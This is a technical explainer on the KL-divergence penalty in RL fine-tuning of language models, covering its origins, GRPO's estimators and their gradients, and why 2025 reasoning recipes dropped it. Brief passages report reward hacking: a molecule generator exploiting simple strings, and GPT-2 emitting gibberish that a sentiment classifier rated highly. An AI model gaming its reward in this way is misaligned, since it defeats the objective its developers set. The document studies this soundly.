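# Dropping the KL penalty in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

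## Training on checkable answers, and the penalty for leaving the starting model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once a model can already write fluent text. For several years their standard recipe combined the score with a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a frozen copy of itself, saved before the reinforcement learning began. This is called the KL penalty because it measures that distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. From 2025, many open recipes for reasoning models, which write out a long worked solution before they answer, set the penalty to zero or close to it. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert reports that developers of such models often dropped it "to enhance learning".

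### Policies, rewards and verifiers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling program draws one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives the probability of that response, written π(y|x). In reinforcement learning, this distribution over responses is called a policy. Each round of training samples responses to a batch of prompts, gives each response a number called the reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more probable. A frozen copy of the starting model is the reference policy, π_ref.

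In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second neural network. People compare responses, this reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on the predictions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this signal at best a proxy for the real objective and says the optimization therefore needs a constraint.

In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a simpler source. A short program compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. The expected reward is then the probability of a correct response, which *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) writes as the sum of π(y|x) over all responses the verifier accepts. Verifiers make mistakes, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) models the verifier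 as a noisy channel that sometimes flips the true verdict. But a rule that compares two numbers stays just as accurate when the policy's prose changes, whereas a reward model trained on older samples of prose may well become less accurate.

With either kind of reward, the penalized objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big),$$

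averaged over prompts, where

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. A response that the trained policy writes ten times as often as the reference contributes ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The average is over the trained policy's responses, which makes this the "reverse" KL divergence. This direction penalizes the policy heavily for writing what the reference would almost never write, and comparatively little for giving up some of what the reference does write. Because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, its logarithm is a sum. The divergence for a whole response is therefore the sum of its tokens' contributions, which becomes a problem when responses are long.

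The coefficient β sets how much the penalty subtracts from the reward for each nat of KL divergence from the starting model. At β = 0.04, each nat subtracts 0.04, so 25 nats cancel the full reward for a correct answer.

### Where the penalty came from

The penalty is older than large language models. Control theorists had already studied KL control, in which an agent maximizes a reward but is penalized for departing from some prior behaviour. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to neural networks that generate sequences. They first trained a small network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its melodies wandered, and 63% of its notes belonged to excessively repeated stretches. They then turned textbook rules of melody (stay in key, resolve leaps, do not keep repeating a note) into a reward, and trained the network further on that reward divided by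 a constant, minus the KL divergence from the original network. The constant has the same role as β.

Repetition fell to almost nothing, and listeners preferred the new melodies. For comparison, the team trained a network on the rules alone. Its melodies drifted until the original network gave their notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what random choice among the 38 available actions would give. Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that their rules were an incomplete measure of a good tune, and that designers often cannot fully trust a hand-written reward. They added the KL term so that the network would keep what it had learned from real songs about anything the rules did not cover.

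Their second experiment, on strings that encode drug-like molecules, already contains a case of reward hacking. The network could earn reward by writing the single letter N or a long run of carbon atoms, and the team prevented this by adding terms to the reward. The trained network still favoured simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and its average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. The paper attributes this partly to carbon already being highly probable under the original network. A penalty on distance from a reference model offers little protection against an exploit that is already likely under that model.

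*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended the penalty to a large pretrained language model and a learned reward. The team, at OpenAI, used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. People picked the best of four continuations of a text, and the team trained a reward model on these choices. The policy was then trained on the reward model's score minus β times the log ratio of policy to reference. The paper gives several purposes for the penalty, including keeping some randomness in the output. The penalty also keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, which is a concern when that model has learned mostly from the reference's samples. On the style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because the labelers judged style and the team relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

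The team removed the penalty and used a sentiment classifier as a stand-in for human judges. The policy then produced the same string of gibberish for quite different prompts ("These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily"), and the classifier rated it 99.97% positive. A bonus for entropy, or randomness in the output, made the text a little more varied but just as meaningless. The penalty had kept the text readable by holding the policy close to a model of English.

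A bug in the same project flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy pursued the opposite of what the labelers wanted while staying close to natural language. Because the labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the policy soon wrote nothing else, in fluent English. The penalty kept the text fluent but could not correct the reversed reward.

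The continuations were only 24 tokens long. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training so that the divergence settled at 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment, or about 0.25 and 0.4 nats per token. For summaries of up to 75 tokens, they fixed β at 0.03 or 0.1, depending on the dataset.

### GRPO and its two restraints

Most open work on reasoning models starts from an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced at the Chinese company DeepSeek. It is a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Ziegler's team had used. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and compares each response with others to the same prompt. For each prompt x, it samples a group of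 G responses from π_old. Its objective averages a contribution from every token, first over the |y_i| tokens of each response, then over the G responses in the group, and finally over prompts. In the notation used above, token t of response i contributes

$$\min\big[A_i\,\rho_{i,t},\ A_i\,\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{i,t},\qquad \rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}|x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t}|x,y_{i,<t})}.$$

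The symbols have these meanings:

- π_θ is the policy in training, with parameters θ, and π_old is the rollout policy, the recent snapshot that generated the responses.
- y_i is the i-th response in the group, |y_i| its length in tokens, y_{i,t} its t-th token and y_{i,<t} everything before that token.
- ρ_{i,t} is the probability ratio: how much more, or less, probable the token has become since the snapshot.
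- A_i is the advantage, the response's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. When a reward comes only at the end, every token of the response carries the same advantage.
- ε is the clipping range, and clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) replaces any ratio outside the range by its nearest edge.
- KL_{i,t} is an estimate, made at a single token, of the divergence of π_θ from the reference, and β is its coefficient.

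If two of a group of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of the two correct responses more probable and the tokens of the other six less probable. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group gives no learning signal. Only the KL term then acts, pulling the policy back towards the reference.

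Clipping applies to the ratio between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the rollout policy, a snapshot taken at the start of each round. Suppose ε is 0.2. Once a token from a correct response is more than 1.2 times as probable as it was in the snapshot, the minimum selects the clipped value, which is constant, so the reward no longer raises the token's probability. Likewise, the reward stops lowering the probability of a token from a wrong response once it falls below 0.8 times its snapshot value. This limits how far the policy moves in one round, but the next round starts with a new snapshot, so the ratios return to 1 and the policy can move as far again. A token that began at 1% and grew by a factor of 1.2 each round would reach 38% after twenty rounds without its ratio ever leaving the clipping range.

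The KL term penalizes the policy's total divergence from the fixed starting model, while clipping only discourages large changes within each update, so it does not account for how far the policy has moved over a thousand small steps. Jaques and colleagues had made the same distinction in their survey of earlier KL-control methods. One of these, Ψ-learning, used the previous iteration's policy as its prior, which leads to cautious updates towards the ordinary optimum of the reward. Jaques and colleagues instead kept the prior fixed, which changes the optimum.

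In the run that introduced GRPO, the KL penalty was active but clipping had effectively no role. Shao and colleagues made a single update after each round of sampling, so the policy was still identical to its snapshot when they computed the update. All ratios therefore equaled 1 (up to numerical error), and there was nothing to clip. They set the KL coefficient β to 0.04, sampled 64 responses per question and capped responses at 1,024 tokens. Although the questions were school and competition mathematics, the reward came from a learned reward model, and they describe the KL penalty in PPO as the standard way to prevent over-optimizing such a model. In PPO practice, the penalty was part of the reward; GRPO moved it into the loss to keep the advantage calculation simple. The value 0.04 was thus used with an imperfect learned reward and fairly short answers.

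### The policy that the penalized objective favours

One can write down exactly which policy maximizes the penalized objective, if for a moment one ignores whether a network can represent it or training can find it. Define

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

That is the reference probability of each response, multiplied by exp(R/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

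$$R(x,y)=\beta\ln\pi^*(y|x)-\beta\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)+\beta\ln Z(x).$$

Put this into J(π). The terms in π_ref cancel against those in the penalty, which leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Z(x) does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the maximum is at π = π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof in compact form and traces it to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). In that paper, Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, in which the reference is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and training approximates the posterior.

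On this reading, the KL penalty changes which policy is optimal as well as slowing training. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all probability on the highest-scoring responses, so if there is a single best response, it produces only that one. They stress that this holds even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward. With the penalty, the optimal policy still spreads probability across many responses, in a distribution shaped by the reference model.

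With a verifier reward, the factor exp(R/β) is 1 for a wrong response and e^(1/β) for a correct one. At β = 0.04 that is e^25, or about 72 billion. If the reference solves a problem 1% of the time, the ideal policy π\* fails on it only about once in 700 million attempts. β would have to be as high as 0.22 for the ideal success rate to drop to one half. The relative probabilities of correct responses stay the same, so if the reference writes one valid solution three times as often as another, π\* does too. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) shows that as β shrinks towards zero, the ideal policy approaches the reference conditioned on being correct, which removes the wrong responses and keeps the rest in proportion.

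When β is exactly zero, the objective is the success rate alone. Every policy that always answers correctly reaches the maximum, whether it spreads its probability over a thousand solutions or repeats one, so the conditioned reference is no longer the unique optimum. Kruszewski and colleagues add that a very small β may not help much in practice, because the reward term dominates the gradient and training tends to concentrate on a few solutions, even though the ideal target is diverse.

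### What a correct answer costs in nats

How much of its reward must a policy give up to become always correct? Take again a problem that the reference solves 1% of the time. The conditioned reference gives every correct response 100 times its old probability and every wrong one probability zero. The log ratio is therefore ln 100 for everything it can write, and the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln\frac{1}{0.01}=\ln 100\approx 4.6\ \text{nats}.$$

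At β = 0.04, the penalty is 0.18 and the reward for a correct answer is 1, so the policy's expected reward rises from 0.01 to 0.82 after subtracting the penalty. Even for a problem that the reference solves once in a million attempts, the KL divergence would be only 13.8 nats and the penalty 0.55. By this calculation, a coefficient of 0.04 doesn't prevent the policy from learning correct answers, and removing the penalty seems unnecessary.

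However, 4.6 nats is only the minimum divergence, reached by a policy that writes exactly what the reference would have written on its correct attempts. Actual training adjusts parameters that all tokens share, so it also changes phrasing, layout, and how often the text checks a step or starts again. The reference may well have written short solutions, while the trained policy writes long ones with many checks. Each of these changes adds to the divergence, whether or not the answer depended on it.

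A small drift per token can add up to a large penalty over a long answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the policy departs from the reference by an average of 0.01 nats per token, which is about the divergence from shifting an even choice between two tokens to 57 against 43. Over 8,000 tokens, a plausible length for a worked solution, the drift totals 80 nats. The penalty is then 3.2 at β = 0.04, more than three times the reward for a correct answer, and 0.08 at β = 0.001. The table applies the same drift to the shorter lengths in the earlier work.

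| Response length | Drift at 0.01 nats per token | Penalty at β = 0.04 | Penalty at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 tokens (continuations, Ziegler and colleagues) | 0.24 nats | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 75 tokens (longest summaries, Ziegler and colleagues) | 0.75 nats | 0.03 | 0.0008 |
| 1,024 tokens (cap in Shao and colleagues) | 10 nats | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 8,000 tokens (long reasoning) | 80 nats | 3.2 | 0.08 |

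In the bottom row, at β = 0.04, a policy that solves every problem has a net value of 1 − 3.2 = −2.2. The untrained reference solves one problem in a hundred and incurs no penalty, so it scores higher, at 0.01. For the successful policy to score higher than the reference, its total drift would have to stay below about 25 nats, or 0.003 nats per token.

These figures illustrate the objective as written at the start, which sums the divergence over the whole response. They do not carry over directly to GRPO, whose formula divides by the length of the response. A drift of 0.01 nats per token therefore contributes 0.0004 at β = 0.04, however long the response is. Comparing that number with a reward of 1 doesn't show whether the penalty is negligible, because GRPO averages the reward signal over the tokens in the same way, and the gradients of the two terms determine how the parameters change.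 The penalty's gradient depends on how the program estimates the divergence and where in the calculation the estimate enters.

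## How the KL penalty is computed and what its gradient does

The KL divergence is an average over every response the policy could write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^120 possible responses of 24 tokens, so no program can enumerate them. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, call the exact calculation intractable. A program could compute the divergence exactly at a single position, because the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, but storing all these probabilities for thousands of positions takes a lot of memory. Training programs therefore usually estimate the divergence from the responses they have already sampled for the reward, using only the probabilities of the tokens the policy wrote.

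### Three estimates of the same number

Take a token y_t that the policy has just sampled, and divide its probability under the reference by its probability under the policy:

$$r_t=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})}.$$

The ratio is below 1 if training has made the token more common and above 1 if training has made it rarer. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, discussed how to turn such ratios into an estimate of the divergence. Three formulas are in common use:

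$$k_1=-\ln r_t,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\ln r_t)^2,\qquad k_3=r_t-1-\ln r_t.$$

k1 is the log ratio from the definition, so its average is exactly the reverse KL divergence. Single values vary widely, though, and can be negative, which a true KL divergence never is. k2 is never negative, but its average is only approximately right. k3 is k1 plus the term r − 1. Over the policy's own tokens r always averages 1, so the extra term leaves the average unchanged, and because ln r never exceeds r − 1, k3 can't be negative either. GRPO uses k3.

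Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens, A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, while the reference model gives each 0.5. The exact KL divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or 0.368 nats.

| | If the policy writes A | If the policy writes B | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.556 | 5 | 1 |
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 |

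k1 and k3 agree on average and on neither token. The usual argument for k3 is that it varies less, but here it varies slightly more, with a standard deviation of 0.67 against 0.66 for k1. Had the policy moved only to 0.6 and 0.4, the figures would be 0.005 for k3 and 0.20 for k1. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, make the general point: k3 can be an effective estimate while the two distributions are close, but its variance can become infinite when they are not.

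### Why a correct estimate can have a wrong gradient

Training changes the model through the gradient of the penalty, and the accuracy of the penalty's value doesn't settle whether the gradient is right. For any estimate k, the gradient of its average has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta k(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k(y)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y)].$$

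Changing the parameters changes the value of k for each token, which gives the first part of the gradient, and how often the model samples each token, which gives the second.

Most programs include only one of the two parts. If the programmer adds k to the loss, automatic differentiation produces only the first part, because the sampling happened earlier, outside the formula. If the programmer subtracts k from the reward, training treats it as a fixed number, like any other reward, and produces only the second part. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that an estimate with the right average can therefore have a gradient with the wrong average. They list GRPO and two open-source projects, TRL and Open Instruct, among the implementations this may affect.

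The difference is easy to calculate for the two-token policy because its only parameter is the log-odds of A. A small increase in the log-odds raises ln π(A) at a rate of 0.1 and lowers ln π(B) at a rate of 0.9. Each version of the penalty multiplies these rates by a different number. Training reduces the penalty, so a positive gradient in the table moves the policy back towards even odds.

| Version of the penalty | Multiplier for A | Multiplier for B | Expected gradient | Effect on the policy |
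|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.198 | Towards the reference, exactly as reverse KL requires |
| k2 in the loss | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.198 | The same |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | 0 | None on average |
| k3 in the loss (GRPO) | 0.444 | −4 | 0.400 | Towards the reference, about twice as strongly |
| k3 in the reward | 0.143 | 2.391 | −0.202 | Away from the reference |

When k1 is in the loss, the reference model has no effect on the gradient. Its probabilities don't depend on the policy's parameters, so differentiating −ln r leaves only the gradient of ln π. That gradient averages to zero because probabilities must add up to 1, so raising some lowers others by the same total. The term therefore adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference, however large β is. Putting k1 in the reward leaves out only this zero-average part, so it gives exactly the right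 gradient on average.

k2 in the loss has the same multipliers as k1 in the reward, as Liu and colleagues proved for responses that come from the current policy. So the one estimate of the three with the wrong average has the right gradient when placed in the loss.

k3 in the reward fails for a simple reason. Training has already made B rarer than it was in the reference, and k3 charges 2.391 for writing it, against 0.143 for A. Subtracting those charges from the reward makes B rarer still. k1 is negative for B, which works as a bonus and brings the token back.

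### What k3 in the loss penalizes

Differentiating k3 gives (1 − r) times the gradient of ln π. Averaged over the policy's tokens, this equals the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π_θ), the forward KL divergence, with the two distributions swapped. Tang and Munos call this "reverse" because it reverses the order they started from. They describe the pull towards the reference as incidental. It comes entirely from the r − 1 term, which was added to reduce variance. Multiplying that term by any constant would leave the estimate unbiased but scale the pull by the same constant.

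The two divergences are nearly equal when the policy is close to the reference, but they favour different policies further out. Take again a problem that the reference solves 1% of the time, now with a one-token answer, at β = 0.04. With reverse KL, the ideal policy almost never fails on it. With forward KL, Tang and Munos give the ideal policy as

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-R(y)},$$

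where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here λ is about 1.0004, and the wrong answers keep a total probability of 0.04 × 0.99 / 1.0004, or roughly 4%. Forward KL averages over what the reference writes, which on this problem is mostly wrong answers, and it grows without limit as the policy stops writing them.

The multipliers also make it possible to compare the penalty with the reward at a single token, which the size of the penalty alone did not allow. When GRPO makes one update per round, the two terms together multiply the gradient of ln π by

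$$A_i-\beta\,(1-r_t).$$

In the earlier group of eight responses, the two correct ones had advantages of about +1.7 and the six incorrect ones about −0.6. Since 1 − r can never exceed 1, a β of 0.04 subtracts at most 0.04 from the 1.7, even if the policy is now a thousand times as likely as the reference to write the token. The penalty has no such limit when the policy is less likely than the reference to write the token. Once the reference gives the token about 15 times the probability that the policy does, the penalty cancels the −0.6, and an incorrect response no longer makes the token rarer. Liu and colleagues describe the same asymmetry. They say the pull levels off for responses that have become more likely under the policy, as is often the case late in training, and can become explosive for those that have become very unlikely. The figures above are for single tokens, but the parameters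 respond to the sum over many thousands of tokens, so a small multiplier doesn't necessarily mean a small effect.

For answers longer than one token, GRPO's penalty is a separate forward KL divergence at each position, conditioned on preceding tokens sampled from the policy. A forward KL divergence between whole responses would instead condition on tokens sampled from the reference model. Tang and Munos conclude that the GRPO term is not part of the gradient of any existing divergence between whole responses.

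Whichever estimate the program uses, adding up separate losses for each token also leaves out an early token's effect on later divergence. An early token can lead the policy into a long passage that the reference model would rarely generate, such as a second check of the result. Divergence then accumulates over the hundreds of tokens that follow, but the per-token losses attribute none of it to the early token. The gradient of the whole-response divergence includes this effect because it multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the sum of the log ratios for that token and all later ones.

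### Experiments with the different placements

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with k1 and k3 in each of the two positions. The training questions came from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and a program checked the answers. The team sampled five responses per question from the current policy, capped them at 1,024 tokens, and compared each response's reward with the mean of the other four. They used β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

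k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. k1 in the loss made Llama's training unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, while the paper's text and a figure caption disagree about the values in between. Shah and colleagues suggest that the zero-average term adds enough variance to upset training. Liu and colleagues had seen no such harm in a smaller GRPO test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and β = 0.5, where runs with k1 in the loss were almost indistinguishable from runs without a penalty. Neither result shows any useful restraint from k1 in the loss, and the noise evidently does more damage in some set-ups than in others.

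The other two placements, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, trained stably, even in asynchronous runs, where the responses came from older policies. Shah and colleagues compared models after 250 training steps on two sets of mathematics problems and on college-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Models trained with k1 in the reward scored higher on every task than those trained with k3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was 6.21% in mathematics and 19.06% in the sciences. For Llama, it was 15.94% in mathematics and 3.65% in the sciences. Because Llama gained more in mathematics, it is hard to read Qwen's 19% as a general benefit for knowledge outside the training domain.

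A further test supports gradient bias as the explanation. Adding an estimate to both the reward and the loss supplies both parts of the gradient, which makes even k3 unbiased. With Qwen at β = 0.1 and 150 steps, all three unbiased versions (k1 in the reward, k1 in both places, and k3 in both places) outperformed k3 in the loss alone. k3 in both places did best on the science questions. In the trained models, the team also found lower forward KL divergence with k3 in the loss alone, as the theory predicts, and lower entropy with k1 in the reward, but they say neither explains the difference in scores.

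A weakness of the comparison is that it holds β fixed, although the same β can give penalties of different strengths. In the two-token example, k3 in the loss pulls twice as hard as k1 in the reward, and the ratio could be quite different over a long response. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by plotting the training reward against the policy's divergence from its reference. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the same MATH questions, k3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient gave similar curves, while k1 in the loss needed the most divergence for the same reward. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so that the policy started far from its reference. In that experiment, the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, but k3 in the loss made little progress. Tang and Munos suspect that long reinforcement-learning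 runs could also move a policy far enough from its reference for the difference to matter, but they did not test this.

Lower values of β gave higher scores in Shah and colleagues' mathematics runs, even for the two stable placements. They repeated the comparison with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a newer and smaller model, on 15,000 generated problems that involve predicting a piece of code's output from its input, or its input from its output. Training with no penalty outperformed every run with a penalty at β = 0.1. Correcting the gradient made the penalty less harmful, but it didn't justify using a strong penalty on these short tasks.

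### Responses from an older policy

So far we have assumed that every response is sampled from the current policy. But many programs make several updates on each batch, and after the first update the policy differs from the rollout policy that generated the responses. GRPO corrects for this in its reward term by weighting each token by the probability ratio ρ, but it does not weight the KL term. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identified this omission and proposed multiplying k3 by the same ratio.

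Suppose the snapshot gave A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the current policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. B then appears in the batch twice as often as the current policy would generate it. The plain average of k3 is 0.593 instead of 0.368, and the gradient of the loss is 0.756 instead of 0.400. Weighting each token by its current probability divided by its snapshot probability, which is 1.125 for A and 0.5 for B, brings the average back to 0.368. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* likewise states that the average of k3 estimates neither KL divergence when the tokens come from any source other than the policy being scored.

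Zhang and colleagues' weight corrects more than the sampling. Because ρ contains the current policy's probability, differentiating ρ·k3 also produces the second part of the gradient, and the two multipliers add up to

$$(r_t-1-\ln r_t)+(1-r_t)=-\ln r_t=k_1.$$

The forward KL gradient thus becomes the reverse KL gradient. This happens even when the current policy and the snapshot are identical, because ρ then equals 1 but its derivative isn't zero. In the example, 0.400 − 0.202 gives the correct value, 0.198. The correction is applied to each token position separately. Shah and colleagues point out that correcting for whole responses means multiplying the weights of all their tokens, a product that varies too much to be practical when responses are long.

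PPO's older arrangement largely avoided the problem because the penalty was inside the reward, so the ratio ρ and the clipping applied to it as well. Zang concludes in a technical note that one can't simply move a penalty from the reward into the loss when the samples come from an older policy.

### Groups that are all right or all wrong

In a group whose responses are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero, and the multiplier A − β(1 − r) reduces to −β(1 − r). The update then lowers the probability of tokens that are more likely under the policy than under the reference, and raises the probability of those that are less likely, whether or not these differences helped the policy find the answer.

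Groups in which every response is correct become common as training succeeds. If the policy solves a problem 95% of the time, all eight responses in a group are correct with probability 0.95^8, or 66%. At a success rate of 99%, the probability is 92%. On problems the policy has nearly mastered, most groups therefore provide no reward signal, and the KL penalty alone pulls the policy back towards a reference model that solved them less reliably. If the policy moves back far enough, mistakes reappear, groups become mixed again, and the reward signal returns. On problems where every response is wrong, the penalty pulls the policy towards a reference model that may have been no more likely to solve them.

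One argument for this behaviour is that the model's parameters are shared, so updates on one problem change its responses to others, including those where the reward currently gives no signal. A penalty that acts on every problem limits these side effects, which was part of its original purpose. This helps if the reference model handled those problems better than the drifting policy does, but is wasted effort otherwise.

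Moving k1 into GRPO's reward would cause a different problem in these groups. Suppose eight responses are all correct and their penalties differ by only about 0.001. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is then also about 0.001, so these tiny differences become advantages of around 1, almost regardless of β. Shah and colleagues' method subtracts a mean without dividing, so their good results for k1 in the reward don't carry over to GRPO unless the program also drops the division or applies it only to the verifier's reward.

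### Which penalty an ablation removes

Most open recipes are based on GRPO, so an experiment that sets β to zero usually compares no penalty with k3 in the loss. If the run without the penalty scores higher, the experiment shows that the k3 term lowered the score. That term pulls the policy towards the reference at each token, with a forward KL gradient and often without its importance weight. The experiment doesn't test the objective J(π), whose ideal policy gives up almost no accuracy at small β. Much of the evidence for removing the penalty comes from comparisons like this.

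The intended penalty, k1 in the reward, would not necessarily have done better at the same β. In a response of 8,000 tokens, it penalizes every token for the log ratios of the whole text. If two correct responses differ by 25 nats in their total log ratio, β = 0.04 makes their penalties differ by 1, as much as the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer. GRPO's version never subtracts more than 0.04 at any one token. For long reasoning, the intended penalty could therefore be a much stronger restraint and might need a far smaller coefficient. Shah and colleagues' mathematics runs, which used 1,024 tokens, do not resolve this question.

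## The recipes that removed the penalty and the reasons they gave

DeepSeek researchers set GRPO's original KL coefficient to 0.04 in 2024, when they used the algorithm to train DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model. The penalty kept the policy close to a reference model that was already competent, and the policy didn't need to move far from it. The reference model had been trained on 776,000 worked examples and solved 82.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and 46.8% of those in MATH. Reinforcement learning raised these scores to 88.2% and 51.7%.

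The reward came from a neural network trained on data that the researchers had labeled with a rule for checking answers. The penalty therefore guarded against the network's mistakes in imitating that rule. The researchers also warned that nobody can guarantee a reliable reward on very complex tasks. They gave the example of PRM800K, a dataset in which trained annotators misjudged about 20% of the steps they checked in mathematical solutions.

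Many of the recipes that dropped the penalty in 2025 changed both conditions. They used the rule's result directly as the reward, and they started from a base model, which has learned to continue text but not how to answer questions. Keeping the trained model close to a base model preserves less that a developer would want to keep.

### Who removed it, and from which models

An early example was *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company StepFun. The team trained base models from the open Qwen2.5 family using PPO with a rule-based reward of 1 or 0 and no KL term of any kind. They made one policy update per round, so clipping had no effect either. Their largest model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems with integer answers. DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same base model.

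In March 2025, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University published *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the recipe that later work cites most often for dropping the KL penalty. *DAPO* kept GRPO's group comparison but removed the KL term and changed several other parts. Four days later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, introduced Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that no longer divides by response length or by the group's standard deviation. They also set β to zero, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model in 27 hours on eight graphics processors.

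ByteDance then returned to PPO and its value network. In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reached 60% on AIME 2024, starting from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DAPO used. They first give the KL-penalized objective, then train with losses that contain no KL term, and do not comment on the difference.

Two other teams started from models that had already been post-trained. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, whose solutions to AIME problems already averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Mistral built its first reasoning model on Mistral Medium 3 and described the training in *Magistral* (2025).

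By 2026, setting β to zero needed little explanation. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did so in *Listwise Policy Optimization* "following recent advances". *AGPO* (2026), which describes a method that the Chinese retailer JD applied to mathematics and search advertising, includes a small comparison of KL coefficients.

| Recipe | Starting model | Reward | β | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO's first run, 2024 | DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B | Learned reward model | 0.04 | Standard protection against over-optimizing a reward model |
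| Open-Reasoner-Zero, Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 base, 0.5B to 32B | 1 for a matching answer, otherwise 0 | 0 | Penalty slows training, uses computation and needs tuning |
| DAPO, Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B base | 1 or −1 by rule, plus a length term | No KL term | Long reasoning takes the policy far from its start anyway |
| Dr. GRPO, Liu, Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rule | 0 | A rule stays accurate as the policy moves; saves memory and computation |
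| VAPO, Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B base | Verifier | No KL term | None |
| Skywork-OR1, He and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7B and 32B | 1 or 0 by rule | 0 | Their own experiment: the penalty held back later gains |
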